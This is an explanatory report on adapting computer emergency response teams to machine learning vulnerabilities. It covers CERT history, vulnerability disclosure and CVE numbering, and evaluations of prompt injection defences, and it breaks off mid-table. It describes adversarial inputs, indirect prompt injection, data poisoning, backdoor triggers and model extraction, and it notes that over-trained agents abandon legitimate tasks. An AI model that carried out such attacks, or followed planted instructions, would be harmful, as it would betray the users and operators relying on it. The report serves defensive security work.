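# Adapting computer emergency response teams to machine learning vulnerabilities

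## What do computer emergency response teams do, and what is a machine learning vulnerability?

A computer emergency response team handles computer security incidents, such as break-ins and outbreaks of malicious software, for a defined group of users. Many teams also handle vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that make such incidents possible. They take in reports, help the maker fix the product and warn the people who use it. CERT, the older abbreviation for these teams, is a registered trademark of Carnegie Mellon University, according to a notice in the Software Engineering Institute's *NC3 Vulnerability Management* (2017). CSIRT, short for computer security incident response team, is the general term.

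These teams developed their procedures for software that has a version number, an owner and, eventually, a patch. Machine learning systems fit that pattern only partly. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, describe machine learning as statistical tools that infer relationships and patterns from data. To recognise spam or a road sign, such a system uses rules that a training process, not a programmer, derived from examples and stored as numbers in a model. An attacker can therefore exploit the examples, the model or the inputs it later receives, as well as bugs in the surrounding program.

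### From one team to a worldwide network

On 2 November 1988, a worm, or self-replicating program, began to spread across the internet, which was then mainly a research network. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had intended a harmless experiment, but the worm reached thousands of computers and overloaded them, so they could not do their normal work or pass on messages. Slayton and Clarke recount in *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020) that computer scientists at American universities and research centres took two days to stop it, working together by email and telephone. At times they had to guess whether a program they received was a repair or another virus.

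The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which sponsored the internet, responded by founding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December 1988, and the first call came in that night. By the end of the first week the centre had four part-time staff. Some of the original staff had never worked in computer security. One of them, Mark Zajicek, answered the telephone, took down the details and passed them to someone at the institute with the right technical knowledge. At first the centre was more a contact that people could trust at any hour than a source of expertise. William Scherlis, who helped to plan it, told Communications of the ACM that it was meant to be a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

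Other teams soon appeared. The US Department of Energy set one up in February 1989, according to LLNL, the national laboratory in Livermore, California, that hosted it. When a second worm, WANK, spread that October, scientists at different sites analysed it separately and made small errors that kept them from recognising that they were all looking at the same worm, Slayton and Clarke write. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a "CERT System" to improve coordination. They renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992, partly because the old name seemed to place the American CERT/CC at the centre of the group.

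When the US standards agency announced FIRST in March 1993, only five of its 21 teams were from outside the United States. Its members now include government agencies and companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). A later SecurityBrief UK report put the membership at more than 837 teams in 115 countries.

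Response teams differ mainly in whom they serve. FIRST's *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019), which lists the services a team may offer, describes a company team as protecting the computers and networks of one organisation, and a coordinating team as the single point of contact for a group of organisations. A national team is a coordinating team for one country, a role held in Britain by the National Cyber Security Centre. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws on interviews and surveys with national teams in countries as different as the Bahamas, Japan and Mauritius. BCS, a British professional body for computing, gives two examples of teams that serve a single sector: CareCERT for the National Health Service and MOD-CERT for the Ministry of Defence.

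Product teams handle security problems in the products a company sells. A large software maker may have both a company team, which responds when an intruder enters the maker's own network, and a product team, which responds when someone finds a security flaw in software that thousands of customers run. FIRST has a separate catalogue for product teams, the *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework*, which includes tasks that other teams seldom have, such as planning the release of a fix and training developers. The teams depend on one another. When a national or company team warns its users about a vulnerability, the information almost always comes from the maker's product team.

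### One software bug, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a web server, the program that delivers web pages. A request longer than the program expects overflows the memory set aside for it, and an intruder can craft a request that makes the server run their code. FIRST divides the handling of such a vulnerability into six services: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

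A team's own staff can discover bugs by reading public sources, by feeding programs masses of malformed input (fuzzing), or while working out how an intruder got into a system. In this case an outsider found the bug, so the team's work starts with report intake. The researcher sends an email or fills in a web form, stating which products have the bug, what an attacker needs to exploit it and what damage could follow. The team acknowledges the report and adds it to any file it already has on the same bug. It handles attachments in isolation, since a report can itself be an attack. A team that does no analysis of its own forwards the report to the product's maker or to another coordinator.

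During analysis, the team confirms that the bug exists, looks for its root cause and considers possible repairs. The root cause here is a buffer overflow, which is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of weakness. Developers who know the type can avoid the same kind of mistake elsewhere. The team or the maker can also score the bug's technical severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST publishes. FIRST acknowledges that root-cause analysis is sometimes too hard for a response team to do thoroughly. In some cases the finder has already done it.

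Coordination means bringing in the people who can repair a vulnerability, usually through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they hear about it before the public does. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a process that starts with a person who has found a vulnerability. That person keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. For ordinary software, researchers and makers have mostly settled on giving the maker some time to prepare a repair before anything is made public.

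All these people need a common name for the bug, so each vulnerability in a product gets a catalogue number called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, leads the programme. According to Spring and colleagues, it had delegated the right to assign numbers to about 120 CVE Numbering Authorities by 2020. CERT/CC is one of them. The catalogue received about 1,500 entries in 1999, its first year, and held about 140,000 by August 2020. CWE types are broader than CVE identifiers. "Buffer overflow" is a CWE type, the overflow in a particular web server has a CVE identifier, and each computer that runs the faulty version is an "instance" of the vulnerability.

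At disclosure the maker, the team or both publish an advisory describing the bug and what to do about it. Users then have to act, and this is the response service. They may apply a fix, which removes the vulnerability, usually by patching or retiring the system. Or they may apply a mitigation, which leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, for example by filtering out over-long requests. Sometimes the only advice is to stop using the product. In 2004 CERT/CC caused controversy by telling people to use a different browser after someone found a vulnerability in the most popular one.

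Much of the response is automated and relies on version numbers. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server. A simple lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, so the administrator knows to install a newer one. US security regulations also require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database. That database accepts only entries with a CVE identifier, so a weakness without one can easily be overlooked.

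Few teams offer all six services. A small national team might only follow public sources and send advisories to its users. It would then leave negotiations with makers to CERT/CC and scanning to each organisation's administrators.

### Handling a vulnerability and handling an incident

Handling a vulnerability and handling an incident are separate jobs, although the same team may do both. A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. It can exist for years before an attacker uses it. An incident is a past or ongoing event, and the team has to find out what the attacker did, contain the damage and restore the systems.

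An early example of incident work came in 1991, when two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA computers. NASA alerted CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the Danish academic network. Slayton and Clarke report that the centre identified and caught the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police, and that the incident led to a permanent response team for the network. The responders urgently needed to find out who the hackers were and how to stop them. With the web server bug above, the urgent task is to find someone who can write a patch, and publicity before the patch is ready may help attackers.

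Each job can create work for the other. If an investigator finds that an intruder used a previously unknown vulnerability, the case goes to the people who handle vulnerabilities. The same division applies to a bank's chatbot. If a customer reports that a certain phrase makes the chatbot show other people's account details, the bank has a vulnerability report. If someone has already used the phrase to copy the details of a thousand accounts, the bank also has an incident.

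### AI as target, tool and source of harm

The term "AI incident" covers much more than attacks of this kind. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, proposes two categories. In "AI under attack", someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. In "misuse or malfunction", the use or failure of an AI system causes harm without any such compromise. Because only misuse needs an attacker, it helps to split the second category in two, giving three roles that AI can play in an incident.

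AI can be the target of an attack, as when someone steals a model or tampers with its training data. It can also be a tool that works as designed for someone with bad aims. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that uses many accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. AI can also cause harm without an attacker, as when a model invents facts or encourages a user's delusions.

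Real cases can fall under more than one heading. Someone who talks a model out of its safety restrictions to get help with a weapon has attacked the model and then used it as a tool. It may also be hard to tell at first whether a wrong answer comes from tampering or from a model that was never very good. But the roles call for people with different expertise. A response team knows how to trace an intruder and protect a system, but has no special knowledge of delusions or bioweapons. This report mainly covers attacks on AI systems, and discusses the other two roles where they share a reporting channel or a law with those attacks.

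### The main attacks on machine learning systems

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current NIST vocabulary for these attacks. It treats predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows about the system. Three goals are familiar from the rest of computer security: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results and obtaining private information. For generative AI, the paper adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

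**Adversarial inputs** make a working model behave wrongly. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a sign-recognition program misread them, though a human driver would still recognise them. In the classic version, the attacker takes an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong answer *t*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack) can calculate which pixels to change. An outsider who can only submit images and read the answers (a "black-box" attack) can find a change that works by trial and error, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. The outsider can also build the attack on a substitute model and try it on the real one, since such inputs often work on both.

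Criminals do not always need mathematical techniques to fool a machine learning system. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several American states were using to check unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some with masks or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. A response team that looked only for the sophisticated attacks in the research literature would miss cases like these.

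**Prompt injection** is the corresponding problem for language models, the models behind chatbots. Text that the model reads acts as an instruction that nobody authorised. This can happen because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents arrive through the same channel, and nothing reliably marks which parts the model should obey. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it where the model will read it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling the assistant to pass on the contents of the conversation. The user is often the victim. Indirect injection can also put a service out of action, for instance when a planted line tells the model to complete a very long task before answering.

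**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. In the same year, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Outsiders could influence both systems because they kept learning after release, but models that learn only once can be poisoned too. Developers collect much of the training text and images for such models from lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change their content. Some people also use "poisoning" for tampering with documents that a model looks up while it is running, but Vassilev and colleagues reserve the word for the training stage and class hostile documents under indirect prompt injection.

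**A planted backdoor** makes a model misbehave only when a secret trigger is present. An attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives them all the same false label, so the model learns to connect the mark with the label. Researchers have done this to face recognition systems using ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers, so that the system mistakes a person wearing the right pair for someone else. The model can perform normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's own training data, because a developer who downloads a ready-made model from a third party may also get a backdoor. Some backdoors have survived both further training on the developer's own data and additional safety training.

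**Model extraction** is the theft of a model through its public interface. For example, if a company sells house-price estimates online, a competitor could submit many invented houses, record the estimates and use them to build an imitation. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the competitor could not extract an exact copy, but it may be satisfied with a model that performs about as well. Researchers have also recovered some internal details of large commercial language models by querying them. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can use it to design adversarial inputs for the original.

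**Recovery of training data** can expose information about people and the contents of documents. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a prompt containing a few details about a person can lead a model to add their telephone number or email address. In some tests, models revealed email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, although they may attach an address to the wrong person. Researchers have also pieced together fragments of *New York Times* articles after giving a model a single sentence. Even the fact that someone's record was in the data can be sensitive, for example if the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease.

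All of these attacks can exploit a vulnerability as CERT/CC defines it. The owner of a road-sign classifier may never have written down that stickers must not change the result, but anyone who relies on the classifier expects this, and the definition includes implicit security policies. Plenty of other unwanted behaviour falls outside the definition. A chatbot that gives dull or rude answers has a flaw that somebody may want to report, but the flaw doesn't necessarily violate a security policy.

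Machine learning systems also have ordinary bugs, which response teams already know how to handle. TensorFlow, a widely used software library for building models, once had a buffer overflow (CVE-2018-10055), the same type of mistake as in the web server above. Spring and colleagues think existing practice handles such bugs without difficulty, because the library has version numbers and developers who can correct the code. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. The term "machine learning vulnerability" is best kept for weaknesses in the model, its training data or its handling of inputs, for which a patch is rarely available.

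## Why can a machine learning vulnerability rarely be patched?

A programmer can fix a buffer overflow in a web server by finding the line that accepts over-long requests, adding a length check and releasing a new version. A machine learning vulnerability usually has no faulty line to fix, because the code runs as written and the weakness is in the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training.

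### A classifier with no mistake in its code

Suppose a classifier decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. It takes 1,000 features, here the brightness of 1,000 pixels, multiplies each by a weight that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀

The classifier labels a picture "stop sign" if its score is positive and "something else" if its score is negative. Each of the classifier's weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. One picture of a stop sign scores +0.8, so the classifier labels it correctly.

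Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most *e* = 0.1. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.8 to −0.2, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign. In general, the score can move by up to *e* times the sum of the absolute weights, *e*(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving this score by about 0.03, so a developer who tests the classifier on noisy pictures may never notice the problem.

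*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this reasoning to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. The possible shift in the score grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than *e*. A classifier of large photographs can therefore go wrong after changes too small for a person to see. Some inputs are not at risk, and a picture that scored +1.2 would have survived the attack above. In general, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change is enough to fool a linear classifier when the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights.

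A programmer has nothing to correct here, because the code multiplies and adds as it should and nobody chose the weights. Halving all the weights wouldn't help, because it would halve both the original score and the amount subtracted from it, and +0.4 minus 0.5 is still negative.

Large neural networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the explanation applies to them. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed networks behaving less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations. One is that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help tell categories apart but that a slight change can disturb. If so, part of a model's accuracy comes from those patterns, and removing them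 would probably cause more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

### Instructions and data in the same text

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained a related problem with language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats that text as an instruction.

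A language model has no such separation. It takes all the text so far and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it, the model processes that line the same way it processes the recruiter's request. The developer can mark where the CV begins and ends, and can train the model to prioritize the recruiter's words. But the model learns this priority only as a tendency, not as a strict rule like the one the database follows. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

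### The possible repairs

**Retraining** changes the model itself and comes closest to a fix when the cause is data poisoning, because a developer who can find the tampered examples can remove them and train again from the start. Finding them may be difficult, and training is expensive. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI noticed a bug that it could have corrected by repairing the dataset and retraining, but decided that the bug did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost. Retraining on clean data does not remove the cause of a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs or prompt injection, since a model can have these weaknesses without any tampering.

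**Adversarial training** adds attacks to the training data, labelled with the right answers. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence on the adversarial images it still got wrong was 81.4 per cent. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86 per cent or more.

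Mitigating a machine learning vulnerability can make the model worse at its job. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79 to 62 per cent, its training used more than a billion additional images, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Protecting against one attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none.

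Developers train language models against prompt injection in much the same way, and training on more attacks doesn't necessarily give a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test by researchers from three universities: KTH in Sweden, Waterloo in Canada and Zhejiang in China. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller set. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger set was mostly rewordings of a few tricks. Training of this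 kind can also teach an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

**Input filters** check text or images before the model acts on them. They are also mitigations, and they are quick to install because the model doesn't change, but they cause false alarms. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. More flexible filters are themselves machine learning models, and an attacker may be able to fool the filter and the model at once.

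**Limits on what the system may do** reduce the harm from a successful attack. David C recommends that ordinary code, outside the language model, should restrict the system's actions. One simple rule is to give a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could use. The programmer Willison (2026) likewise argues that the only safe way to run agents that may face an attack is in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. These limits also make the system less useful, because an assistant that is blocked from sending files can't send them when its user asks.

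It matters who or what enforces the limit. In one case Willison discusses, a classifier that judged an agent's actions let the agent start a malicious program. After the agent detected the compromise, the classifier blocked its command to stop the program. A fixed rule against unknown network connections is less flexible but more predictable.

Withdrawing a vulnerable system is a fix, but everyone who relied on it loses the service. The company that hosts a model can withdraw it quickly, as happened in June 2026 for a reason unrelated to any vulnerability. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that a US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to both Anthropic models. If people have downloaded a model, the developer can only ask them to stop using it.

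### How long defences last

Most of these repairs are mitigations, so their value depends on how well they withstand attacks. A static test only replays a fixed list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker looks at what failed, changes the attack and tries again.

Tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attacks can give opposite results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that added wording to the prompt let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. For one defence based on training, the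 attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time, though Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The tests were severe, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and those who attacked the filters automatically could see each filter's confidence scores.

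Some models have become much harder to attack since then. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in one of 14 computer-use scenarios. In a separate test of web browsing, with the company's strongest safeguards on, they succeeded in none of 129 scenarios.

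Much of that protection came from safeguards outside the model. With those safeguards off, the browsing attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5, and in 71 against another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. With them on, the attacks never succeeded against either model.

When Opus 5 worked on code without additional safeguards, only 0.56 per cent of attempted attacks succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. Filters reduced that to four scenarios. The number of scenarios is more relevant to a response team because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less about their target than the testers did, and that each new attempt makes detection more likely.

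Better attackers can undo a good test result even if the model stays the same. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used AI models to attack other models in 100 scenarios. The attackers tried to trigger an action that was unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless, so the test measured whether a model would follow planted text at all, rather than whether it could recognise a dangerous request.

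With up to 150 queries per scenario, three weaker versions of Google's Gemini never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the test. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the defending model resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios with that limit and in 66 per cent with a limit of 320 queries. Three models with downloadable weights resisted this attacker in only 1 per cent of scenarios with the higher limit. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, so the results show how robust the models are on their own. A model's resistance to prompt injection can apparently weaken as attackers get better tools, whereas a length check that removes a buffer overflow remains effective.

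Checks in ordinary code look more durable, at least for narrow tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine setups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is far easier to write when the developer knows exactly which information to block than when it has to catch bad medical advice.

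There is less evidence on limiting an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) sets out a way to test such limits but leaves open whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attacker. *RAISED* (2026), a newer paper presenting a training defence, is careful to claim robustness only against fixed attacks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack tool, but in most cases the tool received no signal to learn from, and they did not count its failure as evidence that the defence works.

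### Should a disclosure include a working exploit?

If a team can't rely on a patch, it has to find out which systems are exposed and how badly. Lohn and Hoffman argue that people who disclose machine learning vulnerabilities should therefore provide working exploits (the code or inputs that carry out an attack) more often than they do for ordinary software.

They first observe that many models adapt to their users. A phone's face recognition may adjust to its owner's face, and a program that looks for intruders may learn what is normal on one company's network. An input that fools one copy may therefore not fool another. For ordinary software, a security team can rely on version numbers and use digital fingerprints to confirm that a patch is genuine. The team can't use either to tell whether an individually adapted model is vulnerable, so it may have to try the attack.

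Lohn and Hoffman also think that publishing these exploits carries less risk, because attacks that work in a laboratory often fail outside it. Researchers tend to assume that an attacker has the necessary access, and they may ignore changing light or a second sensor. For example, a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher might hide it from a recognition system in most images, but a single frame from the wrong angle could reveal the launcher. Such an exploit would help defenders test their systems, though it would be of limited use to an attacker.

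The point about tailored models is weaker for the general-purpose models of 2026, which many products share. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page. Attacks also carry over between companies' models. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that the benchmark's makers chose partly because they worked on several models. A published exploit could therefore work immediately against products whose operators have never heard of it.

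Products built on the same model still differ in their instructions, tools and safeguards, and those differences can decide whether an attack succeeds. Opus 4.6 was vulnerable when it used a graphical interface, but VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. An operator who knows only the name of the model can't tell how exposed the product is. These differences between products support the demand for exploits, though *Securing AI* gives a different reason for it.

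An instruction planted on a web page is also easier to deliver than a painted pattern, because text doesn't depend on the light or the camera angle. Yet Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported in August that known incidents were still few, even though the security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the most serious risk to language model applications. Attacks may be hard to carry out in practice, or victims may fail to notice or report them.

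Researchers disagree about what to publish. Kurakin and colleagues observe that most teams that build adaptive attacks share neither their code nor their attacking models, for fear of misuse, so other researchers can't repeat the tests on newer models. Nasr and colleagues thought withholding their methods would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. For a widely shared model, it seems safer to give the exploit first to the operators who need to test their products, and give everyone else a description of the risk and the available mitigations. This becomes harder as the number of operators grows, since thousands of companies are unlikely to keep an exploit secret for long.

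### Mitigation in conventional security

This problem may not be entirely new to response teams. Lohn and Hoffman give examples from conventional computing. Spectre and Meltdown were vulnerabilities in processor hardware, so fixes took a long time and made computers run more slowly. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because the service relied on older Windows XP systems for which no patch was available. Response teams already know what to advise people who must keep using a vulnerable system, such as isolating it or watching it more closely.

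Conventional computer emergency response teams can usually expect a fix eventually. Even SQL injection, which caused about a decade of compromises and data leaks, had a remedy that removed the cause. Many machine learning vulnerabilities have no known remedy of this kind, so Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure guidance to put mitigations ahead of patches. Organisations that use the models would then have to do more of the work. A hospital or bank would have to decide how much accuracy or convenience to give up for security, and might need a larger security team to do so.

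It would also need to hear about the vulnerability, and some existing policies make that less likely. When *Securing AI* came out, the British government's policy was not to disclose vulnerabilities it found in software that was unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it reasoned that fixing a single one brought no security benefit. If governments applied the same reasoning to machine learning, they could leave users unaware of weaknesses they could have mitigated themselves.

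## Should a machine learning flaw get a catalogue number and a severity score?

For ordinary software, response teams and administrators organise much of their work around CVE identifiers and severity scores. Spring and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute asked in 2020 what would happen if machine learning flaws got CVE identifiers too. They ran the thought experiment twice, first with an algorithm that developers use to train models and then with two trained models. Each time they followed the flaw through the six services FIRST lists for handling a vulnerability.

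### An identifier for an algorithm

The algorithm was gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. The training program measures the model's errors, works out how a small change to each weight would reduce them, makes those changes and repeats many times. CERT/CC had already warned in a published note, VU#425163, that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify their inputs more or less at will. The note has CERT/CC's own number but no CVE identifier.

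Discovery would change least. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning would count as finders of vulnerabilities, and there are many of them. One widely followed list had more than 1,900 papers since 2014. How many identifiers their findings would need is less clear. The CVE rules allow one for each vulnerability that can be fixed independently. Two different algorithms would get one each, just as two web browsers do when both have a buffer overflow. All the models trained with one algorithm would share its identifier, even if some ran where no attacker could reach them, because nobody could fix them separately.

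Staff who take in reports would have to learn enough about machine learning to understand them, though Spring and colleagues thought a specialist response team could help for a while. Deciding which reports are urgent would be harder, because the same algorithm might have trained both a car's vision system and a program that sorts holiday photos.

During analysis, a team would need to find out whether its own users have the vulnerable algorithm. Organisations already struggle to keep track of the software libraries inside the products they buy, and they often keep no record of models, let alone of how they were trained. A maker might also refuse to name its algorithm, claiming that the choice is a trade secret. Even a complete inventory would not fix the flaw, and Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to build a system that shields a vulnerable algorithm from attackers.

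Coordination would start late because the weakness had been public for years, and the researchers who found it would wonder why anyone was giving it a catalogue number now. No list shows which products use which algorithms, so CERT/CC would not know which makers to contact.

Spring and colleagues were almost certain that disclosure would bring two professional customs into conflict, but they did not predict which would prevail. Security researchers usually give a product's maker time to prepare a fix, while machine learning researchers usually publish an attack without warning anyone. If someone posted a new attack on a widely used algorithm and it got an identifier overnight, the makers of the affected products would hear about it at the same time as the attackers.

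Responding to a flaw depends on scanners, and a scanner that reads version numbers can't detect how a developer trained a model. A flaw might therefore have an identifier that no one matches to a system in use. Or administrators might find every vulnerable system by hand and then have no patch to install. Even so, an owner who learns that a system is riskier than expected can add protection around it or do without it.

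### What the numbering rules required

Spring and colleagues also checked whether the rules of the time allowed CERT/CC, as a CVE Numbering Authority, to give VU#425163 an identifier. The rules left much to each authority's judgement but set out several tests.

If a product's owner calls something a vulnerability, the authority that assigns CVE identifiers must accept that (rule 7.1.1). Gradient descent has no owner, and it would make little sense to hold the closest candidates, the researchers who described its use for neural networks in the late 1980s, responsible for maintaining it. MD5, an old cryptographic algorithm, has a CVE identifier (CVE-2004-2761), but it at least has a standards body behind it.

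An authority should also accept a report if the problem violates a product's security policy (rule 7.1.2). For a classifier, the policy could be an acceptable error rate. An attacker who can produce inputs that it misclassifies at will pushes the error rate past that limit. Under rule 7.1.3, an authority may also accept any report of a vulnerability with a negative impact. Some systems trained by gradient descent would surely suffer such an impact, even if others would not.

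The next test was whether the problem needs one identifier or many. Under rule 7.2.5, that depends on whether developers have a secure way to use the technique. For example, computer arithmetic with decimal fractions has well-known errors, but programmers know how to handle them safely. Each product that mishandles them gets its own identifier, such as CVE-2006-6499. No one knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would have to cover every system that used it.

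The remaining rules were easy to apply. The note was public, the algorithm was available to everyone and the case fell within CERT/CC's usual work. Rule 7.4.8 also requires authorities to consider only the rules. Spring and colleagues concluded that, read literally, the rules entitled VU#425163 to a CVE identifier.

Several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless thought the flaw belonged in CWE, as a general type of weakness. They were uneasy that nobody owned the algorithm, and they pointed out that many models never receive input from an attacker. They also worried about assigning a CVE identifier because many organisations require their staff to fix anything that has one within a set time. If VU#425163 had one, a hospital with such a policy would be in permanent breach for every image classifier it ran, because the only known remedy was to surround the classifier with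 several layers of defence. The hospital would have to switch the classifiers off or grant itself a permanent exception.

A CWE entry sets no deadline, but it triggers no alert either, because scanners and the American patching rules rely on CVE identifiers. A developer may consult CWE while designing a system, but the administrator of a finished product probably won't. CWE already had one relevant entry in 2020, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial inputs. Researchers from Microsoft and Harvard compiled a list of deliberate attacks on machine learning that suggested at least ten more entries.

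Spring and colleagues did not settle whether the rules should change or the analysts should adapt to them. The MD5 precedent supports the rules less than it first appears to, because developers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm but had no such replacement for gradient descent.

### How a classifier gets the highest possible severity score

A CVSS score combines how easy a vulnerability is to exploit with how much damage an attacker can do. Spring and colleagues used version 3.1, in which the scorer answers eight questions, assuming a "reasonable worst case". The worst case for an algorithm could be almost anything. They imagined an attacker who forces a Tesla on autopilot to change lanes and crash. The table compares their answers with those for a program that files photos in the wrong album, and gives the CVSS value for each answer.

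| Question | Algorithm, worst case | Photo sorter |
|---|---|---|
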